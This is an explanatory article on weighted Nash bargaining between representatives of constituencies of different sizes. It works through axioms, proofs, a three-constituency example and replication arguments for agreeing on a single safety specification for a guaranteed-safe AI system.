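# Weighted Nash bargaining between representatives of populations of different sizes

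## Bargaining over one AI specification on behalf of unequal populations

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule from game theory for choosing one agreement when several parties would all gain from agreeing but want different agreements. The mathematician John Nash derived it for two individuals in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), and suggested that it might apply to trade between two nations and to talks between an employer and a labour union. In both cases, each party is a representative bargaining on behalf of a group of people, its constituency. Nash's rule does not depend on the size of the constituency. A later version, the weighted Nash solution, gives each party a weight, which can depend on the size of its constituency or on anything else.

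The choice of weights has become a practical question in AI safety because several governments, firms or institutions may have to accept a single specification for an AI system, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, although their constituencies differ in size by a factor of ten or a hundred. For example, constituency A might have 100 million people, B 25 million and C 4 million. Each has one representative, and the specification takes effect only if all three accept it. C's representative can therefore block the agreement as easily as A's, even though A has 25 times as many people as C.

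### What the parties would be agreeing on

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches in which a developer must back the safety of an AI system with a quantitative guarantee, not only test results. The guarantee rests on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including the uncertainties. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. At best this evidence is a proof that outsiders can check, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

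One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone produce pathogens or toxins, and to accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that the risk from any sequence stays below a fixed bound.

Someone has to set that bound. A constituency with a large biotechnology industry may want it high, so that few legitimate orders fail, while one with weak hospitals may want it very low. The verifier can establish that a system meets either bound, but it can't determine whose wishes the specification should express. Other specifications leave more to argue over than a single number. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a rulebook in which some rules take priority over others, so the parties would also have to agree on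 the ranking. The specification at the far end of their scale encodes everything humans might want in all contexts, which leaves about as much room for disagreement as there could be.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI has the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation", but leaves open how the deliberation should end when people still disagree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats balancing competing preferences as part of writing the specification, separate from designing a system to meet it and verifying that the system does.

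Writing a specification is hard even when every constituency has the same size and the same wishes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but omits the requirement that their dates match, so a useless trip can satisfy every clause. *The Missing Layer* (2026) argues that translating human intent into machine-checkable form is not yet a recognisable engineering discipline. Weighting the constituencies becomes a problem once the parties understand the candidate specifications well enough to prefer different ones.

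Verification does help the bargaining in one respect, because parties that distrust each other have little reason to make concessions for a promise they cannot check. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that proof certificates would let every party confirm compliance with very little trust. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which governments could ratify in large part because each could verify what the others were doing.

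According to *Bargaining Over Bias*, a study of AI fairness, system designers almost always set parameters such as the permitted disparity between groups on their own, even though these choices require agreement among many stakeholders. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had sketched an alternative in an early draft, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Human representatives would negotiate with the help of AI services. A "bargaining solver" would calculate what each candidate policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a bargaining solution. The stakeholders would then decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it. His description of the solver does not specify which bargaining solution it should use.

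He has since called that draft largely outdated, but the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, put its question to economists and political scientists in October 2024. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA asked which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could best handle irreconcilable differences between stakeholders over goals and tolerance of risk. The programme has since moved towards tools for verification and their use in cybersecurity, according to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page.

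### Utilities, lotteries and the feasible set

Applying a bargaining rule requires a measure of what each agreement is worth to each party. Nash used the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which measures the strength of a preference by the risks a party would take for it. Suppose A's representative assigns a utility of 0 to no agreement and 1 to A's favourite specification. If the representative is indifferent between a guaranteed compromise and a lottery with a 70% chance of the favourite and a 30% chance of no agreement, the compromise has a utility of 0.7.

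The zero and unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as with temperature. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe. A utility of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for C is therefore not evidence that the compromise matters more to A than to C. In this theory, a party's utilities can be compared only with each other.

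Each possible agreement then becomes a list of utilities, one for each party, and the feasible set contains every list the parties could reach. Lotteries between agreements count as agreements because they make the feasible set convex (it has no dents), which ensures that Nash's rule always picks exactly one combination of utilities. If a strict specification gives A a utility of 1 and C nothing, and a loose one does the reverse, a fair coin toss between the two gives each of them 1/2. A coin toss over a safety rule may sound odd, and most negotiators would look for an intermediate rule first, but davidad's draft did provide for a public source of random numbers.

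The disagreement payoff is the utility a party gets if the talks fail. For an AI specification, failure might mean that each constituency runs systems under its own rules, or that nobody deploys the system at all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any party can cause disagreement alone. No party will accept less than its disagreement payoff, so the parties bargain over their gains, where a party's gain is its utility from the agreement minus its disagreement payoff.

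Nash also assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, fully know each other's preferences, and are equally skilled at bargaining. Real delegations meet none of these conditions exactly.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

Nash did not model the offers and counter-offers of a negotiation. He listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable outcome should satisfy, and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. In modern terms there are four:

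1. Efficiency: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would give both of them more.
2. Symmetry: if the feasible set and the disagreement payoffs stay the same when the parties change places, the parties receive equal gains.
3. Indifference to the scale of utilities: a change in the zero or the unit of one party's scale does not change the agreement.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, and some of the other options then drop out, they still choose it from the smaller set.

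The only rule that satisfies all four selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their utilities and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. With three or more parties, the product has one factor for each party.

The proof starts by rescaling both utilities so that the agreement with the largest product lies at (1, 1) and disagreement lies at (0, 0). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would raise the product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1) as the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice in that larger set. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, (1, 1) is also the choice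 in the original set, and indifference to scale lets us undo the rescaling.

In the simplest case, two parties divide 1 unit of something, each values its share in proportion to the share's size, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If the first party receives x, the product of gains is x(1 − x). This product is 0.09 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.24 for a split of 0.6 and 0.4. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when each party gets 1/2.

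A party with a better fallback gets a larger share. If the first party could secure 0.2 without an agreement, the rule maximises (x − 0.2)(1 − x), and the first party gets 0.6 and the second 0.4. Their gains are still equal, at 0.4 each.

However, equal treatment under this rule need not produce equal utility gains. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and Jack gives Bill a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5. This does not mean that Bill got the better deal, because each utility scale has an arbitrary unit. The solution gives both parties the same profit only where money serves as the common measure and each party values it in proportion to the amount.

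Two of Nash's axioms have been debated, though neither debate concerns the size of constituencies. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the same rule follows if efficiency is replaced with the condition that an agreement leaves each party better off than disagreement would. Independence of irrelevant alternatives has been more controversial, and Kıbrıs traces a well-known rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, to that controversy.

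### Why symmetry is the contested axiom

Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country bargaining over the tariff that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during accession. The tariff t can be anything from 0 to 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if the accession fails. The Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, so that its utility is the square root of t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The solution thus depends on attitudes to risk but not on population, even though the Union has several hundred million inhabitants and a candidate such as Montenegro has fewer than a million.

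Adding up gains across people within each party's utility does not give larger populations more weight under Nash's rule, because the result does not depend on the scale of each party's utility. Suppose A's representative adds up the gains of all 100 million people in A, and C's representative does the same for the 4 million in C. A's utility is then 100 million times the average gain per person in A, and C's is 4 million times the average gain per person in C. The product of the two utilities is the product of the average gains multiplied by a constant, so the same agreement maximizes both products. These population factors would affect the result if the rule maximized the sum of utilities instead.

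With the scale of utilities ruled out, symmetry gives A and C equal gains whenever their bargaining positions are alike. The model describes a bargaining position only by the feasible set and the disagreement payoffs. Suppose the three constituencies share 129 million dollars, one dollar for every inhabitant, under the conditions of the simple division above. Each representative receives 43 million dollars, which is 43 cents per person in A, 1.72 dollars in B and 10.75 dollars in C.

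Whether this is a defect depends on what the rule is for. Kıbrıs distinguishes a descriptive reading, in which a bargaining rule predicts what negotiators will agree to, from a normative one, in which it recommends an agreement as an arbitrator would. Symmetry has a good defence on the descriptive reading. C's representative can end the talks as easily as A's, and if both would lose equally, A's larger population gives it no obvious reason to concede less. Where size does bring an advantage, for example because a populous country can build a good system of its own, the country's disagreement payoff already includes part of that advantage. Nash explained the axiom as expressing "equality of bargaining skill", so it fails as a description where one delegation is better at bargaining.

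On the normative reading, the defence is much weaker. An arbitrator who believes that people count equally will find it hard to justify giving a person in C 25 times as much as a person in A merely because C's people have a representative to themselves. The usual reply is that the parties are constituencies, and that constituencies deserve equal standing. That is a substantive political view, and anyone who assumes symmetry adopts it without argument.

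Dropping symmetry and keeping the other conditions leaves the family of weighted Nash solutions, in which each party's gain has an exponent, its weight. The remaining axioms do not determine the weights, so the weights need some other justification. One possible basis is bargaining power, since a party may be more skilled or more patient at the table. Another is population, since a representative of more people arguably should count for more. The third is stake, or how much the decision matters to a constituency. These grounds can favour different parties. A small country whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips may have a great deal of power and very few people, while a populous country without an AI industry is in the opposite position. A constituency with little power and few people may still have the most to lose, for instance if the specification governs the system that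 runs its only power grid.

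## The weighted Nash solution and what a weight guarantees

The weighted Nash solution changes Nash's rule in one place. Each party's gain gets an exponent, its weight, and the rule selects the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights, all positive and summing to one. Only their ratios matter, since doubling every weight squares the product and leaves the same agreement on top. Equal weights give Nash's original rule.

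Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, w₁ log(u₁ − d₁) + … + wₙ log(uₙ − dₙ), and the same agreement maximises both. The sum is a weighted average of the logarithms of the gains rather than the gains themselves. Most of the rule's behaviour follows from the shape of the logarithm, which rises steeply near zero and then flattens out. Raising a party's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore adds as much to the sum as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8.

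### What remains when symmetry goes

The exponents come from work on bargainers who lack information about one another. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, showed that their axioms for such cases lead to the agreement that maximises a generalised Nash product. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, returned to Nash's setting and showed that the rules satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are the weighted Nash solutions. Kalai also showed that these solutions arise from Nash's original rule when one adds copies of the bargainers. The result extends to any number of parties.

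Efficiency alone would still allow one party to have a weight of 1 and take everything. Roth also requires an agreement to leave each party better off than disagreement would, which excludes this case and makes every weight positive.

The proof resembles Nash's, but its test case is the simple division of 1 unit between two parties described earlier. A rule that satisfies the remaining axioms must pick some division, say 0.7 for the first party and 0.3 for the second. Any other bargaining problem has an agreement that maximises the weighted product with exponents 0.7 and 0.3, and the utilities can be rescaled so that this agreement gives gains of exactly 0.7 and 0.3. As in Nash's proof, no feasible pair of gains can then have a sum above 1, so the rescaled problem is the test case with some options missing. The rule must therefore choose 0.7 and 0.3 here too, and undoing the rescaling gives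 the weighted solution of the original problem.

The division the rule selects in the simple test case therefore determines what it does in every other case. *Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convexity and Unique Solution* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2009) defines each weighted solution by that division.

### A share and a rate of exchange

When parties divide a fixed sum, each receives a share equal to its weight. Constituencies A, B and C divided 129 million dollars equally under Nash's rule. If their weights are instead their shares of the total population (0.775, 0.194 and 0.031), A receives 100 million dollars, B 25 million and C 4 million, which is one dollar per person in each constituency.

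If the parties have something to fall back on, the weight is a share of the surplus left after each party has received its disagreement payoff. A party with a weight of 0.7 and a fallback of 0.2, facing a party with no fallback, gets 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 of the unit. The weight also equals the share exactly only when utility is proportional to the amount received. In the tariff example from Kıbrıs, the risk-averse candidate country valued a tariff t at the square root of t and got 1/3 instead of 1/2, even though the two countries had equal weights. The square root halves the candidate's exponent, so it would need a weight of 2/3 to get a tariff of 1/2.

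Outside such divisions, a weight is better understood as a rate of exchange between percentage changes in the parties' gains. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) describes the weighted rule through an arbitrator who compares two agreements. The arbitrator multiplies the change in the logarithm of each party's gain by the party's weight, adds the results, and counts the move as an improvement if the total is positive. For small changes, the change in the logarithm is approximately the percentage change in the gain. A's weight is 25 times C's in the example above, so a rise of 0.1% in A's gain makes up for a fall of about 2.5% in C's.

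The rule doesn't need a common scale of utility because it compares percentage changes in gains, and a 1% change is the same on any scale once disagreement counts as zero. Comparing percentages also means that even a small weight always gives C some protection. As C's gain shrinks, a further loss of fixed size becomes a larger percentage of what C has left, and no finite improvement for A can offset the loss of C's entire remaining gain.

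### The guarantee

How much protection does this give? The condition for a maximum supplies an exact answer. Write g₁*, g₂* and so on for the gains at the solution, and g₁, g₂ and so on for the gains from any other feasible agreement. Now consider a lottery that replaces the solution with the other agreement with a tiny probability t. Party i's gain changes by t(gᵢ − gᵢ*), which as a proportion is t(gᵢ − gᵢ*)/gᵢ*. The weighted sum of these proportional changes cannot be positive, or the lottery would beat the solution. Since the weights sum to one, this means that

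w₁g₁/g₁* + w₂g₂/g₂* + … + wₙgₙ/gₙ* ≤ 1

for every feasible agreement. Let the other agreement be party 1's favourite among those that leave nobody worse off than disagreement. None of the terms is then negative, so the first term alone is at most 1, and g₁* is at least w₁g₁. The same argument works for each party in turn. **Every party gets at least its weight times its best attainable gain.**

A party with a weight of 0.2 therefore likes the agreement at least as much as a lottery with a 20% chance of its favourite outcome and an 80% chance of no agreement. This comparison, too, uses only the party's own preferences. The floor can also be pictured as a draw in which each party's chance of winning equals its weight and the winner dictates the agreement. A party that expected to gain nothing if it lost would do at least as well by accepting the weighted Nash solution.

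Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, proved the converse for two parties. If a rule guarantees each party this floor and satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must be the weighted Nash solution with those weights. They draw the straight line that touches the feasible set of gains at the weighted solution, and consider the triangle below it. In that triangle, party 1's best gain is g₁*/w₁ and party 2's is g₂*/w₂, so their guaranteed gains are at least g₁* and g₂*. No other point in the triangle gives both parties at least this much, so the rule must choose (g₁*, g₂*). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it must also choose that point from the original set. The proof needs no separate assumption of efficiency or indifference to scale.

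This guarantee seems a better argument for the rule than Nash's axioms, at least for parties deciding whether to adopt it. A delegation may have no opinion on indifference to scale, but it can understand a promise of at least 20% of its best deal.

The guaranteed floor can be a poor prediction of what a party receives. When the parties divide a fixed sum, each gets exactly its floor, but in other problems a party may receive far more. The floor is also a fraction of the party's best attainable gain, so it can fall even when the party's weight stays the same. If A's fallback improves, A will refuse some agreements it used to accept, which may reduce C's best attainable gain and therefore C's floor.

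### The three-constituency example

The money example is too simple to model a specification, because money divides smoothly and every dollar one party gains is a dollar another loses. Suppose instead that A, B and C each have an ideal specification, which has a utility of 1 for that constituency and 0 for the other two. A compromise specification gives all three 0.7. Disagreement gives everyone 0, and the parties may agree on a lottery over the four specifications.

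With every gain at 0.7, the left-hand side of the inequality above for A's ideal is w_A/0.7, which is at most 1 when A's weight is at most 0.7. The same holds for B and C. The weighted sum of logarithms has no second peak, so an agreement that satisfies the inequality against each of the other specifications is the maximum. The parties therefore adopt the compromise whenever no weight exceeds 0.7, and within that range the weights make no difference, whether A has twice C's weight or ten times as much.

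Now suppose A's weight w is greater than 0.7. The compromise alone would give A less than its floor, so the solution is a lottery between A's ideal, with probability p, and the compromise. A's gain is 0.7 + 0.3p, and B and C each gain 0.7(1 − p). Setting the derivative of w log(0.7 + 0.3p) + (1 − w) log(1 − p) to zero gives p = (w − 0.7)/0.3. A then gains exactly w, and B and C each gain 7(1 − w)/3.

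With the population shares as weights, w is 0.775 and p is 1/4. A gains 0.775, which is exactly its floor. B and C gain 0.525 each, which is far above C's floor of 0.031. B gains no more than C despite having more than six times its weight, because the only specification that would favour B over C would reduce A's gain too much.

Parties who cannot agree on exact weights can still narrow down the outcome. Nakada and Nakamura study rules that reject an agreement only if some alternative beats it, and one version requires the alternative to win under every weighting in a given range. If the parties accept that A's weight lies between 0.6 and 0.775, they only have to settle on a probability between zero and 1/4 for A's ideal. Choosing between 0.4 and 0.6 for A's weight would not change the outcome, provided neither of the others has a weight above 0.7.

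### Computing the agreement

Real negotiations would involve many more candidate specifications, but the calculation remains manageable. The unknowns are the probabilities in the lottery. Each party's expected gain is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and the objective is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (Vazirani, 2009) explains that this makes the problem a convex programme, which means searching for the highest point of a dome-shaped function over a set with no dents. A search that keeps going uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The ellipsoid method, a standard algorithm, can approximate the solution as closely as anyone wants in a reasonable time, provided a computer can quickly check whether a proposed point satisfies the constraints and, if it doesn't, find one that it violates.

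With two parties and linear constraints, the problem is easier still. Vazirani shows that linear programming software can solve it, and that the solution consists of fractions if the inputs are fractions. With three parties, even whole-number inputs can produce irrational probabilities. Rounding to a few decimal places would presumably be enough for a treaty.

Before solving the weighted Nash problem, the parties should check whether any agreement benefits them all. A second programme does this by maximising the smallest gain to any party. If that maximum is zero or less, no agreement benefits every party.

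Checking a proposed solution takes even less work than finding one. Anyone with the list of specifications can put each one's utilities into the inequality from the guarantee. For the solution with w = 0.775, A's ideal gives 0.775/0.775 = 1, and the compromise gives 0.775 × 0.7/0.775 + 0.225 × 0.7/0.525, which is also 1. B's ideal gives 0.37 and C's gives 0.06. No value exceeds 1, so no specification or lottery can improve on the solution. A delegation that distrusts the software can confirm the result with a pocket calculator, but it cannot check whether the other delegations reported their utilities honestly.

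### Short menus without lotteries

All this relies on lotteries, and negotiators may refuse them. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, note that many researchers question the assumptions that lotteries are available and that people maximise expected utility. Qin and colleagues add that a random draw can cause conflict once the parties know the result. This is a serious worry for a safety specification, because if the draw selects A's ideal, B and C are no better off than without an agreement and have good reason to walk away.

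Suppose the parties must choose one of the four specifications outright. They calculate the weighted product for each and take the largest. Each ideal gives at least one party zero, so its product is zero and the compromise wins at any positive weights. A gets 0.7 even with a weight of 0.99. The guarantee therefore no longer holds, which in this case benefits the small constituencies.

They can't count on that. If A's ideal gave B and C 0.3 each instead of nothing, its weighted product would be 0.3^(1 − w), which exceeds the compromise's 0.7 once A's weight w passes about 0.704. B and C would then drop from 0.7 to 0.3 at once, so a dispute over the third decimal place of a weight can decide the whole negotiation.

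At the threshold, the two specifications tie. Qin and colleagues give a two-party example in which the best available combinations lie along two straight segments that meet at an inward bend, running from (1, 0) to (0.3, 0.2) and then to (0, 1). When the first party has a weight of about 0.561, two agreements, roughly (0.56, 0.13) and (0.21, 0.44), have the same weighted product. The weights do not determine which agreement the parties should adopt, and the choice matters a great deal to both.

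Ties can be avoided without lotteries. Qin and colleagues prove that the solution is unique for every choice of weights exactly when the set of logarithms of the gains is convex and its outer edge has no straight, sloping stretches. Some non-convex sets of gains meet this condition, including the possible profits of two firms that have different production costs and cannot pay each other. A short list of separate specifications does not meet it once the parties face a real choice between two of them.

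When several agreements tie for the highest weighted product, the parties need a further rule to choose among them. *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Qin, Tan and Wong, 2023) shows that, for a broad family of non-convex bargaining problems, any rule that always selects a single agreement and satisfies the remaining axioms works in rounds. It maximises one weighted product, then uses a second set of weights to choose among the agreements that tie, then a third set if necessary. Parties that ban lotteries would be wise to agree on the second set of weights before they know whom it will favour.

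Even equal weights guarantee less when the parties have only a few options. Xu and Yoshihara point out that Nash's symmetry axiom combines the idea that the rule should ignore the names of the parties with the idea that parties in the same position should receive the same gain. With lotteries, the two go together. Without lotteries, if the only options give the parties gains of (1, 0.9) or (0.9, 1), the rule can still ignore names by treating both options as equally good, but the parties can gain equally only if they reach no agreement.

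### Weighted sums and the objection to coin tosses

An alternative is to drop the logarithms and maximise a weighted sum of the utilities. Such a sum needs a common scale, and Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, uses one that sets disagreement at 0 and each party's best alternative at 1. He calls the unweighted version the relative utilitarian solution and also characterises a weighted version. The utilities in the three-constituency example are already on this scale, so the two methods can be compared directly.

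The compromise has a weighted sum of 0.7 whatever the weights are, and A's ideal has a weighted sum of w. Both rules therefore move away from the compromise once w exceeds 0.7, but they behave very differently above that weight.

| A's weight | Weighted Nash: A's gain | Weighted Nash: gain of B and of C | Weighted sum: A's gain | Weighted sum: gain of B and of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
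| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.525 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1 | 0 |

(The table assumes that neither B nor C has a weight above 0.7.)

When A's weight is 0.775, the weighted sum selects A's ideal outcome, so B and C gain nothing from holding almost a quarter of the total weight.

The common scale can also make the weighted sum's choice depend on an option that nobody was going to adopt. Let the weights be 0.72 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.2 for C, so that the weighted sum again selects A's ideal. Suppose C's ideal turns out to be technically impossible. The compromise is then C's best remaining option, so its value to C is rescaled from 0.7 to 1. This raises the weighted sum for the compromise to 0.76, above the 0.72 for A's ideal, and the agreement switches to the compromise. The weighted Nash solution does not change, because it satisfies independence of irrelevant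 alternatives.

Some critics think a rule should respond to such losses. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects that Nash's axiom requires the same choice even when a smaller feasible set has shifted the balance of bargaining power. Nakada and Nakamura quote the economist William Thomson, who asked why the compromise should not move against a party if the lost options were mainly ones that would have helped it. In this example the weighted sum moves the other way, and C ends up better off after losing its favourite specification. If losing an option weakens a party, arguing for a lower weight would be clearer than letting the scale change by itself.

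Peitler objects to Nash's rule because it can rank a lottery above every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose an arbitrator has to give a single indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule ranks a coin toss above giving the item directly to either person. But a decision-maker who follows the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so she can never strictly prefer it to both. Nash applied those axioms to each bargainer, and Peitler thinks the group, or an arbitrator acting for it, should satisfy them too.

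Peitler turns this into an axiom called "no benefit of randomization". If a rule chooses an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, that agreement must still be among its choices when they become available. The three-constituency example violates this at a weight of 0.775, because the rule chooses the compromise without lotteries but drops it for a one-in-four chance of A's ideal once lotteries are available. Peitler proves that his axiom, together with efficiency, indifference to scale, a weak form of symmetry and two more technical conditions, leads to the relative utilitarian solution.

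The objection is sound as far as it goes, but no efficient rule can satisfy both Peitler's axiom and the guarantee. Suppose both people in the indivisible-item example have positive weights. Without lotteries, an efficient rule must give the item to one of them. Peitler's axiom requires that allocation to remain acceptable when a lottery is possible, although it leaves the other person with nothing. The guarantee forbids this, since each person should get at least a chance equal to their weight. The curvature of the logarithm, which makes Nash's rule favour the coin toss, also stops a party with a large weight from taking everything.

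Anticipating the appeal to fairness, Peitler argues that an arbitrator is fair if she gives each party equal consideration, which need not make their expected outcomes equal. He suggests that coin tosses attract us for other reasons: people like to see a fair procedure, a toss is a natural way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To set these reasons aside, he asks us to imagine a coin tossed in secret. He also cites the American Arbitration Association, which reports that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5% of cases.

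For a private dispute this is fairly persuasive, because a court can enforce the award against the loser. But constituencies that negotiate over a specification have to consent, and a constituency that expects to gain nothing from an agreement has no reason to do so. They also don't need to form a single rational agent, because it is enough for each to do better by its own preferences with the agreement than without it.

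Still, the guarantee holds only before the draw. At a weight of 0.775, B and C have an expected gain of 0.525, but they get 0.7 with probability 0.75 and nothing otherwise. If a specification has many clauses, the parties might avoid the draw by following A's ideal on some clauses and the compromise on the rest. If the clauses matter about equally and their values add up, following A's ideal on a quarter of them would give each constituency the lottery's expected utility.

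## Why whole-number weights are equivalent to copies of the bargainers

Kalai gave weights a concrete meaning through replication, which replaces one bargainer with several copies that have the same utilities and disagreement payoff. A party with a weight of 2, facing a party with a weight of 1, gets what it would get under Nash's original rule if it sent two identical representatives. Kalai worked with two parties, while Vazirani, who calls a whole-number weight a party's "clout", states the result for any number of parties.

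### The proof

Suppose the parties have whole-number weights n₁, n₂ and so on. Imagine a larger negotiation with n₁ copies of party 1, n₂ copies of party 2 and so on, who must together settle on one of the agreements open to the original parties. The copies of party 1 all value an agreement the same way and have the same fallback, so each receives the same gain, g₁. Likewise, each copy of party 2 receives g₂.

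Nash's original rule maximises the product of everyone's gains. In the larger negotiation, g₁ appears in that product n₁ times and g₂ appears n₂ times, so the product is

g₁^n₁ × g₂^n₂ × …

This is also the weighted product for the original parties. The same agreements are available in both negotiations, so the same agreement has the largest product in both. Dividing every weight by the total number of copies makes the weights sum to one without changing the result. Letting the copies throw away part of their gain doesn't change the result either, because doing so could only make the product smaller.

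If the weights are 2 and 1, and the first party gains x while the second gains 1 − x, the rule maximises x²(1 − x). The slope is 2x − 3x², which is zero at x = 2/3. The product there is about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for an even split.

The tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country works the same way. With one representative each, they settle on a tariff of 1/2. If the Union sent two representatives, each with its utility of 1 − t, the rule would maximise (1 − t)²t and the tariff would fall to 1/3. With 27 such representatives, one for each member state, it would fall to 1/28.

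The tariff falls because, with two Union representatives, a small rise that reduces each one's gain by 1% reduces the product of their gains by about 2%, so the candidate's gain has to increase by more than 2% to justify it. The extra representatives add no new threat, since the first one could already block any tariff the others dislike.

Weighting the three constituencies by population corresponds to giving each one seat per million inhabitants, which makes 100 copies of A's representative, 25 of B's and 4 of C's. Nash's unweighted rule, applied to these 129 seats, selects the same lottery as the population-weighted rule. The seats also make the random draw behind each party's guarantee easier to picture. A holds 100 of the 129 seats, so its chance of winning the draw is 0.775, which equals its weight.

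### Fractions and other weights

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are in the ratio 3 to 2, so three copies of the first party and two of the second reproduce them exactly. The same method works for any list of fractions, once they are written over a common denominator, and therefore for any weights with a finite number of decimals.

No numbers of copies exactly match weights in the ratio √2 to 1, because no two whole numbers have that ratio, but whole numbers can come arbitrarily close. In the simple division, 7 copies against 5 give the first party 0.5833, 17 against 12 give it 0.5862, and 99 against 70 give it 0.5858. The weighted solution for √2 to 1 also gives 0.5858, to four decimals.

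This works in general because the solution changes continuously with the weights. The guarantee keeps every party's gain above a fixed fraction of its best attainable gain, so none of the logarithms in the weighted sum can fall without limit. A small change in the weights therefore changes the sum only slightly for any agreement that could still be the solution. Because the feasible set is convex, the sum is maximized at a single point, and that point approaches the solution for the limiting weights as the weights approach their limit. This last step can fail if the parties have ruled out lotteries, because the agreement may then switch suddenly from one specification to another. The equivalence for whole numbers and fractions still holds in that case, because the products are the same for every agreement.

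Kalai proved that every replication of the bargainers leads to a weighted Nash solution, and that every weighted Nash solution comes from a replication or a limit of replications.

The copies help explain what a weight means, but they aren't useful for calculating an agreement. Vazirani points out that turning a two-party problem into one with many copies loses the properties that make two-party problems easy to solve, so he works with the weighted product directly.

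### What the copies must have in common

The proof requires the copies to have identical preferences, including preferences over lotteries. One copy could still rate agreements from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, because the unit doesn't affect the outcome under Nash's rule. But two people from the same constituency who would choose different specifications are not copies, and an actual constituency of 100 million people contains a great many such pairs.

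The copies also need the same disagreement payoff. Suppose two representatives both receive x from an agreement and the opposing party receives 1 − x, but without an agreement the first representative would get 0 and the second 0.2. Nash's rule maximises x(x − 0.2)(1 − x), which gives x = 0.706. A single party with a weight of 2 would get 0.667 if it had the first representative's disagreement payoff, 0.733 if it had the second's, and 0.700, still slightly less than 0.706, if it had their average. Two regions of one country could be in this position if they wanted the same specification but only one had a regulator that could manage without it.

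Finally, whatever one copy gets from an agreement, all the others must get as well. A specification that binds everyone meets this condition. If the compromise is worth 0.7 to one of A's copies, it is worth 0.7 to each of the 100, and adding another copy doesn't reduce what the others get.

The proof also applies one rule to negotiations of different sizes, but Nash's axioms do not connect the solution for three parties with the solution for 129. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, favours an axiom from the economist Terje Lensberg that does. If some parties' payoffs stay fixed at the agreed level and the others renegotiate what remains, they should reach the same result as before. For example, if three people share a sum equally and one leaves with her third, the other two should still divide the rest equally. Only Nash's rule satisfies this axiom together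 with efficiency, indifference to scale and a condition that the parties' names do not matter. The axiom therefore gives a reason to use the same rule whatever the number of seats.

### Shared decisions and divided money

Money does not meet the condition of a shared decision, because a dollar given to one copy can't also go to the others. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) similarly objects that Kalai's version of replication restricts the copies so much that it suits only a state-controlled economy. The paper proposes a version in which a party's copies can divide the party's gain among themselves however they like. Calvo Ramón, García and Zarzuelo (2001), in *Replication invariance on NTU games*, also use two concepts of replication, which they call conflictual and non-conflictual, and extend both to games in which some players can make a deal without the rest.

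The objection is weaker for an AI specification. A single specification applies to all the copies, so no authority has to make them accept the same outcome.

Nash's rule gives the same answer under both versions as long as the copies divide the gain itself. Suppose one party gains x, which its two copies split, and the other party gains 1 − x. The product is largest when each copy takes x/2, so the rule maximises (x/2)²(1 − x). This is a quarter of x²(1 − x), so both are largest at x = 2/3.

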